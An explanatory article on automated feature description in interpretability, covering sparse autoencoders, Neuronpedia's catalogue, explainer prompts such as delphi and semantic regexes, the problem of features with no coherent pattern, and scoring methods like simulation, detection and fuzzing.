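# Describing neural features with language models, and what to do with features that show no clear pattern

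## Features, activations and catalogues

Automated feature description is a method in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers split a network's internal activity into a very large number of signals, called features, and ask a language model to describe in a sentence what activates each one. The descriptions go into public databases, where other researchers can look up features they find in their own work. The method assumes that the texts that activate a feature have something in common, and that a sentence can describe it.

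### Neurons and their activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a long list of numbers for every token, and a stack of layers rewrites that list until the model can predict the next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called the MLP), which works on each token's list separately.

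The neurons are in the feed-forward part, which multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix, passes each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as one of the numbers between the two matrices. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the incoming list has numbers. A neuron's value on a given token is its activation, and the neuron counts as active when that value is positive.

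The model under study is called the subject model. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and read the passages where it is active. These passages are called activating examples, and those with the highest activations are the top activating examples.

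Often, no short description fits a neuron because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

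Researchers usually suspect that superposition is why a single neuron responds to many concepts. A list of a thousand numbers can represent only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread across many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. Each neuron then plays a part in many concepts, so its activating examples are a mixture. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) present superposition only as a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The case against neurons is also somewhat disputed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the alternative that most of the field adopted.

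### Sparse autoencoders

That alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity of one part of the subject model. Its job is to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few active features out of a great many. In the notation of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, the first half, the encoder, is

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the second half, the decoder, is

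x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The input x is the subject model's list of numbers at one token. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by x gives each feature a number that measures how well x lines up with its row. b_enc adds a learned offset to each number, and a negative offset acts as a threshold that the match must exceed. ReLU then turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, f, is the list of feature activations, which is far longer than x and almost entirely zeros.

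The decoder uses the feature activations to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the subject model's own space, one per feature. The decoder scales each direction by the feature's activation, adds the scaled directions together, and adds a constant vector b_dec. Each feature therefore has an encoder row that determines when it is active and a decoder column that determines what it contributes to x̂.

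Training sets all these numbers by minimising a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one, averaged over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation f_i and the length of its decoder direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Including the length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and the features no sparser.

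Neither term in the loss depends on whether a person can name a feature. Training favours a feature if it helps to rebuild x while few features are active. Templeton's team said they used the loss as a proxy for interpretability, and they found it useful because dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features. A dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE has learned, so even one with a low loss can contain many individual features that nobody can make sense of.

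The same team trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

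The number of features that look dead depends partly on the text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%. A different corpus might also supply different activating examples for a feature.

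"Feature" is a convenient word for either a single neuron or a direction that an SAE has found, since the same methods work for both.

### One feature in a catalogue

Paulo and colleagues include a short example in their instructions to the explainer, the language model that writes the descriptions. The feature in the example is invented, but the format is the one used for real features. Bold type marks the active tokens.

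| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| but really there's more **than meets the eye** | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

The accompanying description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." In all three texts, the values are lower at the start of the idiom than at the end, as expected, because a language model reads from left to right and "over" could begin many other phrases. The one-line description omits this pattern and all the numbers.

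Real features can have equally clear patterns. The best known, feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, activates most strongly on passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A less known example is feature 650 in an SAE on GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, a running list of recent descriptions, shows it with the description "mentions of length measurements, often in inches, feet, miles, km, or metres" and a snippet about something "1,450 metres long".

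A catalogue is a searchable collection of such entries, and Neuronpedia is the main public one. For example, its page for feature 4485 in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B gives the description 'the term "mini" and its variations', which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote. The page also lists the tokens that the feature most directly makes the subject model more likely to produce next, including several spellings of "mini" as well as "Semi", "miniature" and "hybrid". The feature is active on 0.091% of tokens, or about one in 1,100. Visitors can enter their own text to see where a feature is active. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide, they can also vote on descriptions, comment, and add descriptions themselves.

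Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. For a while it was a game in which, according to Lin (2025), *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a service for research groups, which now publish their SAEs there. Its backers include Anthropic and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. When Lin released the code in March 2025, the database held over 60 million features and related items and over 50 million descriptions, for 11 models. It now covers several dozen models, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in addition to the SAE features.

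One feature can have several descriptions, so dividing 50 million descriptions by 60 million features does not give the catalogue's coverage, the share of features that have a description. Feature 3553 in an SAE on Gemma 2B has three on the list of recent descriptions, each from a different OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini's description is economic agreements or negotiations, GPT-4 Turbo's is specific locations or proper nouns, and GPT-4o's is names of places. The snippet next to all three comes from a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*.

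### Why language models write the descriptions

People would probably do some of this work better than language models, but there are too many features. Kim and colleagues count between 16,384 and 262,144 in a typical SAE, and the largest SAEs have far more. Studies that inspect features by hand usually cover around a hundred. At one minute per feature, one person working full-time would need more than two years to inspect 262,144 features, and that is for one SAE on one layer of one model. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of having a language model describe a million features at $200.

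The idea is older than SAEs. Early work tested whether a network's activity tracked concepts from a fixed list, so it could find only what the researchers had thought to look for. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues published MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of neurons in vision models. It picks the wording most strongly associated with the parts of images on which a neuron is active (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). In 2023 OpenAI moved to text with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2. That October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer and put the features online for anyone to browse (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). They started from a layer of 512 neurons and ended with more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* summary.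 Work on Claude 3 Sonnet followed in May 2024, and that October Paulo and colleagues released an open-source pipeline that can describe the features of any SAE. By then it was routine to train an SAE, have a language model describe its features, and upload the results.

### When the examples share nothing

The routine produces a sentence for any feature that has activating examples, even if those examples have nothing in common. In at least one large dictionary, they mostly do not. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 200 random features from Neuronpedia, all belonging to a 262,000-feature SAE on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top activating examples showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate description and 22 an inaccurate one. This is a single SAE on a single layer, and the researchers judged coherence themselves,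 so the 77.5% is not a reliable estimate for other dictionaries. Still, the share is too large to attribute to a few bad features.

Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* list shows what explainers write in such cases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described one feature as "gibberish/randomness", another as "seemingly random tokens in running text", and a third as "unclear". On GPT-2 Small, one explainer attributed a feature to unrelated sequences of characters and another attributed the same feature to punctuation and formatting markers. Neuronpedia displays both explanations. Another feature's description on the site is that the neuron did not seem to activate on any of the examples provided, which is a comment on the prompt rather than the feature.

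All of these strings fill the description field, and they matter because people search the catalogue by the meaning of its descriptions. If the explainer invents a topic for a feature, people searching for that topic will find the feature. Searches by topic won't turn up a feature marked "unclear", though a reader who comes across it at least knows that the explainer found no pattern. When a feature's examples share nothing, should the catalogue give the explainer's best guess or say that no pattern was found?

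## How a language model writes a description from activating examples

An explainer reads a few dozen text snippets that a pipeline has selected and marked up, rather than examining the feature directly. It also follows instructions about what kind of sentence to write. The snippets and the instructions can both determine whether it finds a pattern. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, delphi, is a good one to follow step by step because they published its prompt and tested most of its settings. It comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

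### From ten million tokens to one sentence

Delphi first runs text through the subject model and the SAE and stores every activation above zero. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text, in batches of 256. Most features are rare, so even this much text gives the pipeline few examples to choose from for many features in a large dictionary. In the 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features were active on at most 200 of the ten million tokens, compared with around 10% in a 16,000-feature SAE on the same model.

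For each feature, delphi picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens at any position. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in each snippet, and a list underneath gives their activations, as in the idiom example above. The researchers expect such short snippets to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text. Longer snippets would mean either showing fewer of them or using a stronger explainer, so the researchers left those features for later.

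The explainer is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It may write several lines, but delphi keeps only the last one, which follows a fixed tag. The snippets for one real feature included "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Llama described the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". The second half of the description is much closer to the snippets than the first.

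Writing the descriptions costs $200 per million. Checking them with the same Llama model costs about 30 times as much, an estimated $588 per 100,000 features, even with the cheaper of the team's two main scoring methods.

### What the explainer is told

The prompt opens by telling the model that it is "a meticulous AI researcher" looking for patterns in language. It asks for a short description that summarises what the examples have in common, without listing tokens or mentioning the angle brackets. It also includes two guidelines that matter when the examples are a mixture: "Do not make lists of possible interpretations," and that the model need not mention the examples if they are uninformative. Like most such prompts, it gives no wording to use when no pattern fits.

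Because delphi bans lists, an umbrella term is the natural way to describe a mixture of patterns. The prompt in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) instead tells the explainer to name the two or three most prominent specific patterns when the examples are diverse, and to avoid vague umbrella terms.

After the guidelines, the prompt gives few-shot examples, which are worked cases for the model to imitate. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reprints the three that Neuronpedia adopted from delphi. The first is the set of idioms. In the second, the active token is the ending of "wider", "taller", "smaller" and "deeper", and the sample answer is 'The token "er" at the end of a comparative adjective describing size.' The third marks "house", "box", "smoking area" and "way?" in four snippets, mostly just before a quotation mark. Its sample answer is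 "Nouns representing a distinct object that contains something, sometimes preceding a quotation mark."

But the "way" in "getting in the way" doesn't contain anything, so the third answer fits only three of its four snippets. That answer is supposed to show the explainer what a good description looks like. All three cases also end in a pattern, so a model that imitates them will tend to find one.

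### Which examples to show

The obvious choice is to show the model the top activating examples, but one can also sample at random from all activating examples, or sort them by activation into ten equal groups (deciles) and sample from each. Paulo and colleagues compared all three methods using two scores, detection and fuzzing. In both, a second language model reads the description. For detection it judges whether the description fits a text, and for fuzzing it judges whether the description fits the marked tokens in a text. A perfect description scores 1, guessing scores about 0.5, and a description assigned at random scored 0.51.

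Their "buffer" feature shows how top examples can mislead. Given only the top examples, Llama described the concept of a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects, whether in chemistry, in data processing or as a physical barrier. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote a description that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters, but its strongest activations are on one word with a clear meaning, so an explainer given only those examples will describe that meaning.

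Another feature showed the reverse. From randomly sampled examples, Llama wrote that the active tokens often come before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". This description scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than a random description. From the top examples, Llama wrote that the feature responds to descriptions of food and of events with food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both. A feature can therefore seem to have no pattern just because of which examples the pipeline drew.

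Across several hundred features, the choice of examples made only a small difference to the scores. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with top examples, 0.76 with random ones and 0.77 with examples from every decile. For detection, the medians were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74. Descriptions written from top examples helped more with ruling out texts on which the feature is inactive, but less with recognising texts on which it is weakly active.

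Broad sampling did better partly because the researchers scored each description on activating examples from all ten deciles, which favors an explainer that has seen all ten. They point out that this effect would disappear if they scored only on the most strongly activating texts. On a third score, which uses a small embedding model to compare the description with each text, top examples scored highest, at 0.70 against 0.68 for deciles and 0.66 for random sampling. But a researcher usually looks up a feature because it was active, often weakly, on some ordinary piece of text, and the broader test is closer to that use.

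Methods still differ in which activating examples they show the model. Neuronpedia's version of the delphi prompt uses Paulo's wording but, according to Boggust and colleagues, shows the top 20 examples rather than a broad sample. One baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025) is a compromise that draws 15 examples evenly from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations.

A more recent pipeline, from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), gives the explainer more information. It describes features that help tell AI-written text from human text. The researchers sort documents into groups by how strongly the feature is active, add a group in which it is inactive, and draw ten documents across the groups. They cut each document to a snippet and highlight every token where the feature's activation is above 10% of its maximum. Google's Gemini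 3.1 Flash-Lite then sees the snippets under their group headings and writes a description of at most 20 words. With the food feature, an explainer could in principle see from this layout that the top group is about food and the bottom one is noise, which a shuffled list of 40 snippets doesn't show.

### Which settings matter

Paulo and colleagues varied the other settings one at a time on a test set of more than 500 features (100 for the human descriptions). The table lists median scores.

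| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 40 examples, Llama 70B, activations listed | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| No activations listed | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A human as explainer | 0.75 | 0.74 |

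Giving the explainer more examples helped a little, up to about 40. Snippet length and text source made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was clearly worse as an explainer than the 70-billion one, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not clearly better than the larger Llama. The researchers had tuned their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with its own prompt.

With chain of thought, the explainer reasons in writing before it answers. In delphi, it lists some of the marked words, notes what the texts share, and then writes its description. This takes considerably more time and computing, but the scores stayed the same or fell slightly. In July 2024, EleutherAI reported that in an earlier version of the pipeline, the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions when it received extra information or reasoned at length.

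The human result is surprising given the early work. In 2023 OpenAI found that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of neurons than people did. The two comparisons don't show how much explainers improved in between, because they used different subject models, and OpenAI tested neurons while Paulo tested SAE features. On simulation, the older score that OpenAI introduced, the human in Paulo's test still scored higher, at 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.30 for Claude.

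All these differences are small next to those between features, some of which are much harder to describe than others. A better prompt can raise the fuzzing score by a few hundredths, but with the standard settings, the middle half of the features had scores from 0.67 to 0.86. When the researchers ran delphi on the neurons of the same model, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token, the median score fell to 0.62.

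### Neuronpedia's prompts

For a long time, most descriptions on Neuronpedia were generated using the token-activation pair format, which OpenAI devised in 2023. Boggust and colleagues describe Neuronpedia's version, in which the explainer gets the top five activating examples, each up to 64 tokens long. Every token is on its own line, followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt ends with "the main thing this neuron does is find" for the explainer to complete, wording that presupposes the neuron has a main function.

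Its few-shot examples encourage generalizing from little evidence even more than delphi's do. One consists of two film-review excerpts. In the first, only the word "arrest" is active, in a joke about saccharine movies causing cardiac arrest. In the second, nothing is active. The sample answer is "words related to physical medical conditions", which shows the explainer a general category drawn from a single word.

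In June 2025 Neuronpedia introduced a different prompt, as Lin explained in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). It contains four lists:

- the tokens on which the feature is most active in each example
- the tokens that come immediately after those
- the ten output tokens that the feature most strongly promotes
- the texts themselves, cut to 24 tokens around the peak

The promoted tokens come from the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying this direction by the matrix that turns the subject model's final list of numbers into predictions gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the feature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. The explainer goes through the lists in stages, looking for one with a pattern, and answers in as few words as possible. On Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, one description by OpenAI's o3 still includes its working: "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS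 mostly photography terms → photo captions".

Lin gives three features for which this worked better, all from transcoders on Gemma 2 2B. (A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to compute a layer's output from its input.) The old prompt had produced a description of the first feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, and the new explainer described the feature as "cities". For the second, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced only "citation numbers" with the old prompt. The token after the peak was "8" every time, so the new description is "say 8". The list of following tokens revealed this, while the promoted tokens were unrelated to the number. The third feature's description went from 23 words to one, "sounds".

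Lin chose these examples to present the method and gives no measured comparison. Lin also concedes that a prompt built around lists of single tokens may miss subtler patterns in longer texts, though no such case had turned up by then. The descriptions can also be too short for a reader to see what they are based on. For one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, the same page lists "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. The snippet for both is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so the first description is a piece of a word and the second is the topic of the text.

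A later prompt drops most of the instructions, relies on the explainer's judgement, and sets a limit of 3 to 20 words. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page shows descriptions produced with this prompt for Gemma 3 27B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the explainer. Many are short and clear, such as "browser developer tools", but one runs to hundreds of words because the explainer's entire reasoning ended up in the description field. The most active tokens for that feature were "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG", and the text breaks off before the explainer settles on a description.

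Another Neuronpedia entry discusses *The Importance of Being Earnest*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and other titles at length before giving the description "famous titles and their continuation" in its last line. The explainer produced an answer, but the step that should have kept only that answer failed. A third entry displays reasoning about texts on pig placenta, zip archives, Paralympic shooting and a North Korean diplomat, again with no answer at the end. Delphi's simple rule of keeping only the tagged last line protects against displaying the reasoning, as long as the explainer gets far enough to write that line.

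### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

Sampling several descriptions and choosing between them makes the final description depend less on chance. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, so they described the two directions separately.

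In one method, researchers give an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, 10 to 20 of a neuron's top activating examples with the active tokens in brackets, plus one few-shot example. They run it many times per neuron, varying the activating examples so that the descriptions differ. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The researchers keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

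One neuron's top examples included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about datasets, a Fedora bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Of five sampled descriptions, two were about technical terms or official documents and scored 0.04 and 0.01. One about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The fifth, a list of word fragments containing "ab" in Latin or Cyrillic letters, scored 0.86. That fragment appears in "ABLE", in the bug report's "NOTABUG" and in the Italian "stabilito". A pipeline that sampled only one description would probably have stored a vague remark about technical language or marked the neuron as unclear.

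The average score of the best description rises with the number of samples, quickly at first and then more slowly. To get good descriptions with less sampling, Choi and colleagues took the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o mini to write the best one directly. The untrained model would have needed about 150 samples to match the trained one with 50. They then used the trained model's descriptions to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama as an explainer, and it scored slightly higher still. So a small model can be a good explainer if it is trained for the task, even though the same model did poorly in Paulo's test with only a prompt.

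For the public database, Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 descriptions from the trained GPT-4o mini. On 100 random neurons, these scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert, one of the researchers. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the expert could see the scores and revise but made only about three attempts per neuron, and because the simulator had been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer. With a simulator that had no such training, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may pick up links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person, and would then give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to readers.

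They also varied parts of the prompt. Bracketed tokens led to better scores than token-activation pairs with every simulator they used. Adding more few-shot examples or chain of thought made the descriptions worse. They suspect that both make the answers less varied, which matters when only the best one is kept, but the extra few-shot examples hurt even with a single sample.

The procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, including scoring and both directions, which is some 230 times the price of a delphi description without a score. Since all the examples come from the top of the activation range, the method does not solve the problem of the "buffer" feature. The team noticed cases where the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations that their descriptions might not cover.

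### Descriptions in a restricted language

The methods so far all produce free English, in which an explainer can be vague without breaking any rule. Boggust and colleagues, at MIT and Apple, had the explainer write in a small formal language that they call semantic regexes, after the regular expressions that programmers use to search for text. They designed it by going through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding an element whenever a recurring pattern called for one. These are the main elements:

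| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | words in the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state" but not "blue skies" |

Elements can appear in sequence, be optional, or be alternatives separated by a vertical bar. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that activates on times of day with "p.m." The prompt for GPT-4o mini contains the top 10 activating examples, with highlights on tokens above 30% of the maximum activation, and four few-shot examples of the language in use.

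The researchers compared descriptions in the restricted language with two kinds of English description, one from token-activation pairs and one from Neuronpedia's version of the delphi prompt, on 100 features per layer in three SAEs. They conclude that the restricted language is as accurate as English. Their statistical test, which allowed a 5% margin, confirms this for all three SAEs on the score for whether texts written from the description activate the feature, but for only one SAE on detection. This is still a good result, given that the explainer had learned the language from a page of instructions.

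The regexes are much shorter than the delphi-style descriptions, with a median of 41 characters against 139. They are also more stable, though most still changed when the researchers drew new random samples of a feature's examples and reran the explainer. It produced an identical description 33.6% of the time with regexes, 12.2% with token-activation pairs and 0% with the delphi-style prompt. These numbers exaggerate how unstable English descriptions are, because two English sentences can mean the same thing in different words. But a program can easily recognise identical regexes, which helps in finding duplicate features.

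In a study with 24 AI experts, each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The study used 12 features with accurate descriptions in both regex and English, and regexes did at least as well as English on 9 of them. Everyone who read the regex for "p.m." times included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the English version took it to mean any time in the evening. English did better for a feature that responds to days of the week inside full sentences. Many people who read the regex `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The English description mentioned specific events, and people who read it wrote longer phrases that worked better.

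*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also breaks descriptions into structured components and refines them over several rounds, and it reports better explanations as a result. The method is partly meant for polysemantic features, which a single sentence tends to describe too broadly.

Semantic regexes can describe simple mixtures. For example, the description `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` shows that a feature responds to two unrelated things. When the mixture is messier, the explainer lists alternatives such as "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all under the heading of syntax. Boggust and colleagues count these descriptions as failures, but they are easy to recognise, whereas an English sentence about function words in varied contexts would look much like any other description in the catalogue.

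## How a description is scored

An explainer will produce a description for almost any set of snippets, so a pipeline also needs a way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. Most pipelines test whether a reader who knows nothing else about the feature can use the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The reader is usually a second language model, called the scorer.

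A description can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. Recall is the share of activating texts that the description fits, and precision is the share of the texts it fits that activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It fits every activating text but also many others, so it has high recall and low precision. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

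### Simulation

OpenAI introduced the original score in May 2023, together with its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. William Saunders, one of the researchers, came up with the first version. GPT-4 also acts as the simulator, which reads the description and a text and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulator assigns a probability to each whole number on the scale, and the prediction is the weighted average, so 60% on 8 and 40% on 3 gives 6.

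The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, over all tokens t in all the scoring texts:

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. Suppose a text has five tokens with real activations 0, 0, 8, 2, 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2, so the differences from the average are −2, −2, 6, 0, −2 and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2. The products of the paired differences add up to 4 + 4 + 48 + 0 + 4 = 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for the first list and 80 for the second, so r = 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

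Missing the small activation on the fourth token lowers the score only slightly, but misplacing the peak lowers it a lot. If the simulator had predicted 10 on the fourth token instead of the third, the products would add up to zero and the score would be zero, even though the prediction was only one token off. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predicting 5 on the third token instead of 10 would still score 0.97.

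The score also depends on which texts are used. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mix of top-activating and random texts. This mix became standard in later work.

Correlation was itself a cheap substitute for a test that OpenAI considered better. In that test, called ablation scoring, the researchers run the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measure how much its next-token predictions change:

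ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the simulated activations. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron is fixed at its average value. Distance here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. A score of 1 means replacing the real activations with simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means the simulation is no better than the average. This score takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy. The team also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was relying on wording that means nothing to a human reader.

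Most of the first descriptions scored poorly by this measure. Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000, or about one in 300, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said that most of these well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to describe many interesting ones well. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger subject models.

Even the best scores somewhat overstated how accurate the descriptions were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats the descriptions as yes-or-no predictions of when a neuron is active, and tests only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored highest. Precision was 0.64, meaning the neuron was inactive in about a third of the cases where its description predicted activity. Recall was 0.50, meaning the description missed half of the cases where the neuron was active.

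OpenAI also searched for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. The search starts from a random direction in a layer, then alternates between describing the direction and adjusting it so that its activations better match the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. These high scores are partly a product of the method, which fits each direction to its description. Still, the result suggested that neurons were part of the reason descriptions scored poorly. A few months later, SAEs offered another way to find directions.

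### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the numerical prediction with a yes-or-no prediction of whether the feature is active. An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. They therefore treated a description as a classifier that should separate activating texts from non-activating ones. They devised four scores based on this idea, and a fifth for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output.

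In detection, the scorer sees the description and five texts in random order, with no tokens marked. It answers with a list of five ones and zeros, where a one means the text fits the description. The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the description is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a text about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard, but rejects one about a defensive end. The example is therefore inconsistent about how strictly the scorer should read a description.

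The researchers used 200 texts per feature. Half were activating, with ten from each decile of the activation range, and half were non-activating. The score is the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

The score is the average of the share of activating texts the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects. A scorer that accepts 70 of 100 activating texts and rejects 84 of 100 non-activating ones gets 0.77, while one that accepts everything gets 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading whenever the two groups differ in size. In EleutherAI's first version, which had 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones, a scorer that accepted everything would have been right 71% of the time.

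Fuzzing at least partly tests whether a description fits the places in a text where the feature is active, which detection does not test. The scorer receives texts with some tokens marked by double angle brackets, and it accepts a text only if every marked token fits the description. In the football example, the scorer should reject a text about offensive line coaches because the marked words are "about" and "men". The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing exposes specific weaknesses in a program.

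How hard fuzzing is depends on how the pipeline produces the wrongly marked texts. EleutherAI's 2024 version marked the wrong tokens in activating texts, so the scorer had to know which words mattered. It almost completely failed to spot the wrong marks, and the researchers suspected that the task was too hard. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the version on that site marks random tokens in non-activating texts. A scorer can reject many of these without considering the marks, because the whole text is off topic. The scorer may not need the description either, since *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a rule based on counting the marks outscored the language models on Neuronpedia's stored runs.

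### Surprisal and embedding scoring

The other two scores give each text a number instead of a yes or no. Paulo and colleagues turn these numbers into a score for the description using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random activating text gets a higher number than a random non-activating one. For example, if two activating texts get 3 and 1, and two non-activating texts get 2 and 0, the activating text is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. As with balanced accuracy, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but the AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between yes and no.

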